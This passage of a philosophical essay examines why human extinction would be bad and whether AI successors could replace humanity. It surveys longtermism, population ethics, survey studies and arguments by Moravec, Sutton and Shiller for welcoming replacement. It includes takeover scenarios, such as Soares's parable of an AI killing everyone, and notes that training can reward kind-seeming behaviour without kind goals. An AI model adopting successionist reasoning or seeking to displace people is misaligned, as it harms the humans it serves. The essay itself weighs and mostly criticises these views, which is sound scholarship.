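| Sagan | About 5 billion people live on Earth for 10 million years | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
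| Bostrom, Earth only | At least 1 billion people live on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, biological humans in space | People settle the part of the universe they can reach | 10³² |
| Bostrom, digital minds in space | Computers throughout that region run minds like ours | 10⁵² |

The last row counts only if such minds would have wellbeing, which is disputed. But even the second row makes tiny changes in risk look important. With that row's figure, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million saves 100 million lives on average across all possible outcomes.

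All these figures assume that humanity lasts a very long time, and high estimates of today's dangers make this less likely. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, cite a survey in which 80 experts gave a median estimate of 6 per cent for the chance of extinction this century. If the risk stayed at 6 per cent in every century, we could expect humanity to survive only about

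$$\frac{0.94}{0.06}\approx 16$$

centuries. At 5 billion people a century, that is about 78 billion future people, over 6,000 times fewer than Sagan's 500 trillion. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this kind of reasoning against longtermists who are gloomy about the present and also expect a vast future.

They can answer that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall once people are wiser or have spread to other planets. For humanity to last 10 million years on average, the risk would have to fall to about one in 100,000 per century. Nobody knows whether that will happen, but even a 1 per cent chance of Sagan's future adds 5 trillion lives to the expected total. Even 78 billion lives is nearly ten times the number of people alive today.

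### What we need successors for

Mogensen observes that the deaths alone can't be what makes extinction distinctively bad, because billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly. But if humanity survives, others will outlive them. Several philosophers have tried to explain why this matters without appealing to total happiness.

Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew you would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks most people would be dismayed and would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher whose treatment was still decades away might see no point in going to work. To show that this reaction isn't only grief for people who would die early, he adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody is killed but everyone has become infertile.

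In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. We know that we will die and still find things worth doing, but the imminent end of humanity would do far more to undermine our ability to value anything. He doesn't deny that people are terrified of death.

Mark Johnston compares Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's life has value only because another follows, the last generation's life has none, and so neither does the life of any generation before it. Scheffler can reply that most projects need successors only for a while. Someone who plants an oak, for example, needs people to be around in 200 years but not in 200 million.

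The argument still explains only part of the loss. It describes what living people would suffer if they knew the end was near. If an AI killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to suffer in this way.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end and not only for what it produces. He thinks the right way to respond to this value is to sustain humanity, which doesn't require creating as many happy people as possible. Similarly, someone who treasures the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it but needn't want everyone to learn it.

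Frick's view explains two judgements that seem to conflict. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) considers the third child she could have had but didn't. Few of us would mourn the child or say she did anything wrong, yet many would consider it terrible if there were no more children at all. On Frick's view, her decision did no damage to humanity, but humanity would end if everyone decided to have no more children. The view also makes the exponents in Bostrom's estimates much less important, because humanity could be secure with a few million people.

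Fanciullo rejects such "additional value" views in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* and thinks they inevitably lead to conflicts. One conflict would arise if every future life were miserable. If humanity's final value were great enough, it would be better for those people to live in misery than for humanity to end. A value too small to have that result might also be too small to explain why extinction would be so terrible. Frick could say that humanity has this value only while people's lives are good enough, but then his explanation would depend partly on welfare. According to *‘Humanity’*, he also leaves open what "the survival of humanity" means, so it isn't clear what we would have to preserve.

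Extinction would also end human projects. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought an early end would be a misfortune because humanity would leave important business unfinished. Parfit counted ethics as part of that business. He argued that non-religious ethics could still make great progress, since many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960. Sagan added that our ancestors' lives are significant partly because of what they contributed to their descendants' future. But projects can't justify survival indefinitely, because some might one day be complete and others, such as conquest, would be better abandoned.

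Humans are also the only known moral agents, creatures that can ask whether they ought to help a stranger and act on the answer. If we died out, there might be none left anywhere. But only moral agents can be cruel in the full sense, so Benatar could reply that extinction would also remove the only known wrongdoers. The loss is clear only if the capacity for morality is valuable in itself or if we will use it better than we have so far.

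### Whether a person who never lives loses anything

One objection comes from Jan Narveson, who argued in 1967 that happiness is good because it is good for somebody, so we should make people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. On this view, the 500 trillion people in Sagan's calculation would lose nothing by never existing, and extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who actually live.

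Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would bring pain or death to existing people, and it would traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, because objections to a principle must come from people, and neither the unborn nor civilisation can raise one. If everyone freely chose childlessness and nobody was distressed, extinction would therefore wrong no one. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls positions of this general kind equivalence views.

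In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to Finneron-Burns and Frick, who both hold that merely possible people have no claim on us. Beard and Kaczmarek think neither theory requires this. They use Parfit's late idea that coming into existence can be good for a person without being *better* for that person than never existing. If so, possible people could have a claim, though a weaker one than existing people have. This helps answer the objection that unborn people have no worse state to escape from, but it leaves open who is wronged if we ignore the claim, which was Narveson's main point.

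Parfit's non-identity problem is more awkward for Narveson. Suppose a government chooses a cheap, risky energy policy that will cause a catastrophe in 300 years. The policy changes where people work and whom they meet, so different couples form and different children are born. After three centuries, nobody alive would have existed if the government had chosen a safe policy. The catastrophe kills thousands of people, but if their lives were worth living until then, the policy was not worse for any of them. Parfit thinks there must be an objection to such a policy, and most of us would agree.

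Narveson could say that the government still violates the victims' rights, even though they would not otherwise have existed. That may explain why the catastrophe is wrong, but it works less well if the government merely uses up resources and leaves later people poorer. To explain why this is bad, it seems we have to compare how good different people's lives would be, which is easy on the total view. Once we do that, it's harder to insist that the absence of any people can't matter.

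### The repugnant conclusion

The total view also has an awkward consequence, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It implies that a world where lives are barely worth living can be better than a world where lives are very good, if it has enough people. For example, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion, but two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of 2 trillion. Longtermists use the same multiplication to argue that extinction would be an enormous loss.

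One way to avoid the problem is to say that some lives are so limited that it would be better if nobody lived them, even though they are barely worth living for the people who do. Parfit calls the threshold for such lives the Bad Level. He then constructs a version of the problem in which even the worst lives are slightly above this level. The numbers below are illustrative, and the population is always ten billion.

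| Future | First 2,000 years | Next 2,000 years | Many later millennia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 100, then 90 | Nobody | Nobody |
| A | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Z | 11 | 11 | 11 |

In A+, the Sun grows hotter and ends human history after 2,000 excellent years. In A, those years go even better, and then people survive the heat by moving into caves, where life is poor but above the Bad Level. Parfit thinks it would be absurd to call A+ better, since everyone in it is worse off than the people on the surface in A, and the people in the caves have lives worth living. B is better than A, because people in the first 2,000 years lose 20 each and as many people in the next 2,000 gain 80 each. Further steps like this eventually lead to Z, where nobody's life is ever much better than life in the caves. If each step is an improvement, Z is better than A+.

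This challenges people who reject the total view but still want humanity to survive whenever life would be worth living. They think digging the caves is worthwhile, and Parfit's steps lead from that judgment to Z. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided the problem.

Some longtermists think we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Greaves, MacAskill and Ord, signed a statement that a theory can be adequate even if it implies this conclusion. We are bad at imagining trillions of people, so our distaste may be unreliable, and the rival theories have repugnant conclusions too. For example, suppose we rank worlds by average wellbeing and start with a billion people at 100. Adding one tortured person at −100 lowers the average less than adding a thousand people with decent lives at 50, so on this ranking it is better to add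 the tortured person.

Longtermists can also make their case without the total view. They might count a life as an improvement only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some level, say 20. Two trillion lives with wellbeing of 1 would then make the world worse, while 500 trillion lives at 100 would still be immensely good. But a long future of lives at 15 would be worse than extinction, even though all those people would be glad to be alive.

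### What people say when someone asks them

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

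Some participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, survival led to a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who found the second difference greater, and so considered extinction uniquely bad.

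| Participants | Standard | Zebras | Sterility | Reminder | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 British adults | 23 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 77 |
| 855 American adults | 19 | 35 | 29 | 39 | 67 |
| 196 Oxford students | 37 | – | – | – | 77 |
| 71 people whose top cause was reducing existential risk | 86 | – | – | – | 95 |

Parfit was right about most people. They seem to focus on the victims and forget the future, since more of them found extinction uniquely bad when it came about through sterility, without any deaths, or when they were reminded of the future. The sterility result is less certain than the others because the difference was not statistically significant among Americans. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit.

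Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might come to agree with Parfit if they thought more carefully. They may be right, but reminding people about the future isn't neutral, and reminding them about the victims might have pushed them the other way. In the utopian version, the researchers described a better future but also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been thinking of ideal goods rather than happiness.

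The same team ran the replications with American and student samples, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison. Coleman and colleagues, one of whom also belonged to that team, asked simpler questions. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent of participants said extinction within the next century would be bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. The earlier team had found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans thought extinction would be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, so they don't ignore the future altogether.

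Learning to multiply probabilities by stakes doesn't seem to make people give preventing extinction a higher priority. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a 10 to 15 minute lesson in this method and told them to apply it. The lesson made no difference to how highly participants ranked preventing extinction against goals such as better healthcare. They may have rejected the method for this purpose, failed to apply it, or already been using something like it.

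Narveson's view gets little support from ordinary opinion either. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, and found that people thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. On Narveson's view, creating happy people is neutral. Participants also thought that a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall.

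### If the future holds more suffering than happiness

The utopian version raised the figures so much because it guaranteed a good future. Without that guarantee, the longtermist calculation could favour extinction. Suppose that *N* people will live, a share *q* of them have terrible lives, each good life adds *g* and each terrible one subtracts *b*. The value of the future is

$$N\big[(1-q)g-qb\big],$$

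which is positive only if *q* is less than *g*/(*g* + *b*). If a terrible life is as bad as a good life is good, the future is worth having as long as fewer than half of all lives are terrible. If it is a hundred times as bad, the limit is about 1 per cent. A larger *N* makes a good future better and a bad future worse, so Bostrom's figures can't tell us which kind we face.

Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that participants, on average, wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. A few very high answers can pull up an average, and the organisation has an interest in the result. Still, people seem to want far more than a simple majority of good lives in a new world, so a ratio of a hundred to one is not absurd.

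Some philosophers think no ratio would be enough. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how this could follow from two plausible principles:

1. Some number of truly terrible lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad.
2. However many happy lives we add to the world, the result is worse than adding nobody if enough slightly bad lives come with them.

The second principle implies that enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any number of happy ones. By the first, the terrible lives are even worse than those slightly bad lives, so they would also outweigh any number of happy ones. A longtermist can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the first principle and saying that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than any amount of torture, but many people would find that very hard to accept.

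In "Pessimism about the Future", Roger Crisp also takes seriously the idea that no amount of ordinary pleasure could make up for extreme agony. If that is right, a long future is worrying even if nearly everyone in it is happy, because a very small share of Sagan's 500 trillion people would still be a great many people in agony.

A 2016 paper by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor drew attention to risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, in which future suffering would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. A permanent dictatorship might cause it deliberately, or a spacefaring economy might cause it as a by-product. Factory farming is an example of suffering as a by-product, since farmers don't want animals to suffer but cause suffering by producing cheap meat. If Sagan's future people slaughtered land animals at today's rate of about ten per person per year, they would slaughter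 about 5 × 10¹⁷, or a thousand for each human life. A calculation that counted only humans would therefore leave out most of the creatures affected.

Optimists reply that people pursue happiness for its own sake but rarely pursue misery for its own sake, so greater power should increase happiness more than misery. For example, if lab-grown meat became cheap, people could end most factory farming for purely selfish reasons. This is a good reason for moderate hope, but cheaper methods don't always cause less suffering. Factory farms spread because they were cheaper than the farms they replaced.

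In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill separates the chance that we survive from how good the future will be if we do. If we had an 80 per cent chance of survival, and the future after survival were worth 10 per cent of the best we could achieve, the expected value would be 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. The second gain is 36 times as large, so MacAskill thinks longtermists should give more attention to the quality of the future. Survival is still worth having in this example because the future has positive value. If that value were −10 per cent, making survival certain would lower the expected value.

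Humans won't exist forever, so the philosopher Toby Handfield asks when our species should end. He argues that the main reasons to go on are partial, because they arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour humanity's survival for a time, but he expects them to favour ending it eventually. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between loyalty to one another and a duty to let humanity end.

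Even so, a longtermist who doesn't know whether the future will be good or bad overall has a reason to prefer survival for now. People who survive can learn more about suffering and stop having children later if the future looks bad enough, but nobody can reverse extinction. The value of keeping that choice open depends on whether later generations will be free to choose and will care about those who suffer. Under a permanent dictatorship that profited from misery, they might have neither the freedom nor the desire to end the misery.

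## Whether AI successors would make up for the loss of humanity

Most of what longtermists fear losing would survive if someone else took our place. An AI successor is an AI or society of AIs that replaces humanity and supposedly carries on what was valuable about it. Successors might finish our science, make art and enjoy their lives, perhaps in much greater numbers than people ever could. Step 4 then looks easier to accept, because the world without humans wouldn't be empty.

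### The case for welcoming successors

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec argued that culture had overtaken genes as the main way people shape their descendants, and that machines would soon continue that culture without us. He regarded these machines as our children. Truthdig quotes a 1989 article in which he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has less than a century left and offers advice on hastening its end.

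Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (a method in which an AI learns from rewards), gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. He said that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we shouldn't resist. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argued that year that it might be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AIs autonomy one day. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that AIs or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us:

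1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

These claims are about what is likely, not what would be better. Patel accepted all four but replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that he would have wanted to know what kind before supporting it. Sutton is optimistic for separate reasons. He thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change, and he sees designed minds as the latest great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He says we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them.

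Sutton also wants any change to be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his first reason, because if nobody can stop succession, nobody can make sure that people have agreed to it.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast called The Trajectory, is more selective and wants a "worthy successor". Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* describes a symposium he held for about 100 people, including staff from major AI laboratories. He called for AI with consciousness and autopoiesis, a system's ability to generate itself, and hoped it would discover kinds of value that humans can't. Autopoiesis would help successors to last, but bacteria have it too, so a successor's worth would have to depend mostly on consciousness. The cosmologist Martin Rees also makes consciousness the condition in The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, an episode subtitled "If They're Conscious,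 We Should Step Aside".

At Faggella's invitation-only symposium on worthy successors, the former congressman Brad Carson disagreed with him, saying that AI could be "just a tool for us", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

### Who counts as a pro-extinctionist

The blogger Scott Alexander complains in *Against Against Handover* that critics of successionism often lump two ideas together. What he calls "true successionism" is the view that AIs should take over even if they kill people or ignore their interests. "Handoverism" is the view that people should put their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of power might serve those interests well. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and asks whether we would vote for a wise, honest AI that stood for president. Others fear that any handover would be permanent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in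 *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that every alternative to handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all. But both sides want people to be around afterwards, so handoverism is closer to the AI rule that might solve the climate problem than to replacement.

Torres calls the people who would welcome AI successors pro-extinctionists. The label clearly fits Moravec. It fits Sutton less well, because he expects AI to succeed us and advises people to feel positive about it, which isn't quite the same as saying it would make the world better. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) extends the charge to Altman, who wrote in 2017 that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or merge with AI. On Truthdig's reading, merging would also end our species, because everyone would become a digital being.

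In the narrow sense of extinction, that is correct. But if a woman has a brain implant at 40 and lives happily to 200, nobody has died and nobody has replaced her, so most of the reasons for fearing extinction don't apply. They might apply if merging meant copying her brain onto a computer and discarding the original, because it isn't clear that the copy would be her. The charge is therefore much stronger against that kind of merging than against implants.

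### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful argument that we should make way for AI. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), reasons as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness and the capacity for love and joy.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and bodies that age.
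3. If we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and the land and energy that support human lives could support much better artificial ones.
5. We could die out gradually and in relative comfort, with our artificial offspring for company.
6. So, once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

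He rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't think anyone should stop people from having children. He isn't even sure we would have an obligation to die out. He concludes only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing for our species to do.

Shiller assumes premises 1 and 2 and argues for premise 3. Ruining the climate for our own gain, like adopting Parfit's risky energy policy, seems wrong even if it makes no particular future person worse off. We must be objecting to the choice of a future with less wellbeing over one with more. Shiller thinks we should object equally when somebody declines to improve the future. He adds that almost every large policy has some bad effects in the distant future, so if benefits didn't count, we could hardly do anything.

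This is a good argument for caring about the quality of future lives. It doesn't follow that humans must be replaced, because premise 4 assumes that people and successors compete for the same resources. If an artificial person could be just as happy on a hundredth of the energy that a human uses, the supply that supports 8 billion of us would support 800 billion of them, and the exchange would be an improvement on the total view. But the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as people use, so successors who collected most of it could spare us, like the forests, with very little loss of energy. Nearly all the benefit of Shiller's utopia would come from creating the artificial people rather than from getting rid of humans.

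Shiller himself allows for something similar. He considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, and replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that we could in any case keep a "token number" of people in small communities. *Homo sapiens* would then survive, which could satisfy someone who values the survival of humanity but doesn't mind how many of us there are, though it might not satisfy a couple who would have no descendants.

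He also considers the objection that we could improve ourselves instead, but he thinks starting from scratch would be easier because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair. That may be true of ageing. But starting from scratch has its own difficulties, and premises 1 and 2 assume that we would overcome them.

### Whether successors would be conscious

A being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being, as it does to be a person with toothache but presumably not a toaster. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a civilisation far more advanced than ours in which nobody was conscious. He called it "a Disneyland without children". Its factories would run and its scientists would make discoveries, but nobody would benefit.

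To argue that machines could be conscious, Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that simulates a patient's brain one thin layer at a time. The patient stays awake and can press a button to switch between the real layer and its simulation. If he notices no difference, the surgeon removes the real layer and goes deeper, until the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer. The button can't prove that his experience survived, because an accurate simulation would make him say he felt fine whether or not he did. Still, it would be strange if his experience faded while he went on sincerely describing it in detail.

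Shiller similarly argues that if artificial neurons did everything that natural ones do, the resulting creature would act just as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think that it felt as we do. Both arguments are about machines that copy the workings of a brain, which today's language models don't do. These models learn to continue text that people have written, so they would often talk as if they had feelings even if they had none.

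Recent research has not settled whether AI could be conscious. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a study of 256 people that tested two leading theories of consciousness, global workspace theory and integrated information theory, against each other. Some of the main predictions of each theory failed. Under global workspace theory, a system is conscious if it broadcasts information widely among its parts, which a computer could do. But under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and an ordinary computer would have almost none, whatever software it ran.

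In another 2025 study, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests some models have a limited and unreliable ability to monitor their own states. However, a system could monitor its states without feeling anything.

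Experts are unsure whether AI will become conscious. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and their colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that some AI would have subjective experience was 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. These are guesses about whether any conscious AI will exist, so we can't infer from them how likely it is that the particular AI that replaced us would be conscious.

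A few philosophers doubt that consciousness is necessary for wellbeing. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a system that feels nothing might still have wellbeing if it has desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. On that view, things could go well or badly for the unconscious AIs in Bostrom's Disneyland. But few of us would be consoled if our successors got what they wanted without enjoying any of it.

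### Whether their lives would go well

Conscious successors could also be miserable. Shiller is confident that we can do better than evolution, which shaped our ancestors to survive and reproduce rather than to be happy. But AI companies train their systems to be useful, which isn't the same as being happy. And once successors could copy themselves, something like natural selection would again favor reproduction over happiness.

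Bostrom describes how competition might remove whatever makes life worthwhile. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of AI worker. One works all the time, and its population doubles every month. The other spends a tenth of its resources on play, so its population grows by only 90 per cent a month. After *n* months, the number of tireless workers for each playful one is

$$\left(\frac{2}{1.9}\right)^n,$$

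which is about 22 after five years and 470 after ten. Nobody has to dislike play for this to happen. The same process could eliminate consciousness, if it turned out that unconscious systems could do the same work more cheaply.

The result isn't inevitable. Play may make workers more creative, as it seems to do for people, and a government of successors could limit copying or guarantee everyone some leisure. These rules would have to apply almost everywhere, since any region without them would soon outgrow the rest. Shiller's utopia therefore needs good institutions as well as good design, and the institutions would have to last as long as the successors.

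### Whether they would value anything worthwhile

A single AI that took over the world might not care about creating happy minds. This is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's main argument against replacing humanity with AI. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence someday. But they think an AI built in a race would probably kill everyone and fill the galaxies with nothing of value.

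Soares illustrates this with a parable about an engineer who isn't worried about AI, because he values complexity and expects the AI's goals to be complex. The AI then kills everyone, tears stars apart for energy and uses it to stage puppet shows across the galaxies. The shows are complex, since the puppets never say the same thing twice, but the AI has no feelings and there is no audience. The parable is a good answer to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Truthdig quotes as finding beauty in our small part in a scheme that leads the universe towards greater complexity.

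Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that tolerance of alien values doesn't require us to hand over the future. Most possible minds aren't tolerant. If we gave complete power to one that wanted only puppet shows, it would use the resources that every other civilisation needed, including strange civilisations we would have been glad to share the universe with.

The weak point is the step from "most possible minds" to the minds that engineers will build. Companies train an AI on human writing and then on human judgements rather than picking a mind at random, so it might well absorb some human concern for others. The economist Robin Hanson stresses this in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, where he writes that AIs are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can. But training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave kindly because it cares about kindness or because kind behaviour gets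 rewarded. Sutton says that designed intelligence is intelligence we understand. That isn't yet true, since engineers can't reliably read an AI's goals from its billions of internal numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain of a bad outcome than this evidence justifies, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming a good one either.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a further problem in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. Suppose that values have to match ours very closely, because a superintelligence that pursued even slightly different values to the extreme would make the future worthless. Other people's values differ from ours too, so on this reasoning a stranger with absolute power might ruin the future almost as surely as an AI would, and perhaps our own grandchildren might as well. If we trust our grandchildren to inherit the future anyway, we can't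 believe that every difference in values would ruin it.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that every AI would be an acceptable successor. He thinks deciding who inherits the future shouldn't become a contest in which each side tries to impose its values on everything. People with very different values can live together if they follow norms such as tolerance and respect for what belongs to others, and those norms might also apply between people and AIs. An AI that killed us to make room for itself would violate those norms, however refined its tastes.

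### One premise, opposite verdicts

Longtermists who accept the total view believe that wellbeing counts equally whoever has it. This premise can make replacement by AI look like the greatest possible disaster or like a huge improvement. Suppose the future humans would otherwise have is worth 1. Let *c* be the chance that the successors are conscious, and let *v* be the value of their future if they are. If unconscious successors have no wellbeing, the expected value of the successors' future is *cv*.

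| Chance that successors are conscious | Value of their future if they are | Expected value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1 | 0.9 | Slightly worse than a human future |
| 10 per cent | 1 | 0.1 | Nearly as bad as an empty universe |
| 10 per cent | 100 | 10 | Far better than a human future |
| 50 per cent | −1 | −0.5 | Worse than an empty universe |

People who agree completely about ethics can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about machines. The third row also shows that a large possible gain can outweigh a serious doubt. The possibility of a hundredfold gain would decide the matter even if there were a 90 per cent chance that nobody would be conscious.

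But that hundredfold gain is hard to justify. If conscious machines could have such a good future, surviving humans could create them too, after learning more about consciousness. A future without humans should be compared with the best future humans might build, which might include both people and machines. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when they reject the idea that we must choose between racing ahead and keeping the universe for humans forever.

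The same disagreement affects a common argument for slowing AI down. Many utilitarians say that extinction would destroy almost all future value, while a delay would lose only a little time, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. This reasoning works well for an asteroid impact, but after an AI takeover there might still be a civilisation, run by AIs instead of people. Some critics conclude that the argument for delay rests on an unstated assumption that such a civilisation would be worth very little, and that this assumption comes from a preference for our own species. In their view, we know too little about future AIs to expect them to create less value than humans would. They add that delay would also harm people, because some would die before AI could improve medicine.

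Utilitarians can argue for delaying AI without this assumption, though it is fair to ask them to defend it. If the future lasts 10 million years, delaying AI by ten years loses about a millionth of it. On the total view, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance that our successors are conscious and happy by more than one in a million, even if the survival of *Homo sapiens* counts for nothing. Critics would have to show that delay doesn't improve the odds, for example because it lets less careful developers catch up.

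We know that people are conscious and that many of them care about the happiness of others, but we don't know either of these things about a future AI. A good future needs several conditions to all hold, and the failure of one can be enough to spoil it. If the chances that AI successors would be conscious, live good lives and have decent values were each 50 per cent and independent, the chance of getting all three would be only one in eight.

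### Whether one kind of being can replace another

But if all the conditions hold and the successors are conscious, happy and kind, some of what we value would pass to them without loss. A proof is no worse if a machine discovers it, and successors could go on performing Shakespeare. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, thinks they could even make our lives more meaningful. He draws on the idea of a collective afterlife, the human-like lives that continue after we die. If the researchers in Scheffler's example despair because nobody will benefit from their work, artificial patients and students might give them a reason to go on.

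This is a reason to create artificial offspring, but not a reason for humanity to die out. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) distinguish the two, holding that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve humanity. They would turn to humanoid robots only as a last resort, if climate change or an incurable virus pushed us to the edge of extinction. The robots could then preserve our value and pass it on.

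The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that replacing something can be a loss even when the new thing is better, because we have reason to preserve particular valuable things and not only to maximise the amount of value in the world. A family that refused to exchange their grandmother for a slightly kinder and healthier one wouldn't be miscalculating, because valuing her partly means wanting *her* to be there. If humanity is valuable in this way, as Frick believes, a happier species would be a good addition to the world but not a substitute for humanity.

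Cohen's view has limits. He didn't think we should always preserve existing things, so a big enough improvement could still justify replacing humanity with AIs. His view also concerns what already exists, and every person now alive will die whether or not AIs succeed us. Replacement would end things that pass from one generation to the next, such as a family, a language or the species itself. People value these things but accept enormous changes in them. Hardly anyone in England could now follow a conversation from the year 1000, and few people regard this as a catastrophe.

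Hanson thinks AIs could be our descendants, just as we are our ancestors' descendants. In the general theory of evolution, he says, a thing's descendants are the later things it causes to resemble it, and DNA is only one way of doing this. He argues that because evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals and indulgent towards descendants, we should be indulgent towards AIs. But his definition is so broad that, as he admits, when a kicked pebble knocks another in the same direction, the second pebble is technically a descendant, so we can't use the definition to decide what to care about. People love their children as particular individuals, not because the children resemble them. Hanson also includes doing little harm to other descendants among the things that make descendants worth indulging, and an AI that killed our children would not meet that condition.

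### The charge of speciesism

Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The term comes from debates about animals, but the Google co-founder Larry Page used it in an argument with Elon Musk about AI. Musk feared that machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans over digital life. Shiller similarly suspects that people reject his conclusion out of attachment to their own kind, which he compares to biases in favour of one's own sex or race.

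The charge is justified against someone who admits that an AI can suffer but says its suffering doesn't matter because the AI runs on silicon. It doesn't apply to people who doubt that the AI can suffer, or who expect it to fill the universe with things that seem conscious but feel nothing. They hold everyone to the same standard and think the AI would fall short of it.

It also misses people who would give successors equal weight but still don't want to be replaced. Danes report happier lives than the Portuguese do, but nobody thinks the Portuguese should therefore stop having children so that Danes can use Portugal. Even if both groups matter equally, people with good lives have no duty to disappear because others could make better use of their resources. Shiller could answer that the gap between us and his artificial creatures would be much larger than the gap between the Portuguese and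 the Danes, but most people wouldn't change their minds even if Danes were ten times as happy.

In his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006), Bernard Williams imagined wise, benevolent and fair aliens who concluded after careful study that the world would be better without us. Someone who rejected every preference for humans would have to help the aliens. Williams thought the right question for such a person was "Which side are you on?" He denied that loyalty to humanity resembles racism, because racists usually feel obliged to invent reasons why others are inferior, whereas "it's a human being" can be a reason in itself.

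Attachment to humanity is a legitimate reason to want it to continue, as long as it doesn't become an excuse to mistreat other minds. People have used loyalty to their own group to defend slavery and conquest, and loyalty to humanity wouldn't entitle us to torture conscious machines for entertainment. But preferring to have human descendants doesn't in itself harm anyone, because successors who are never created don't exist to be harmed.

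### What the public thinks

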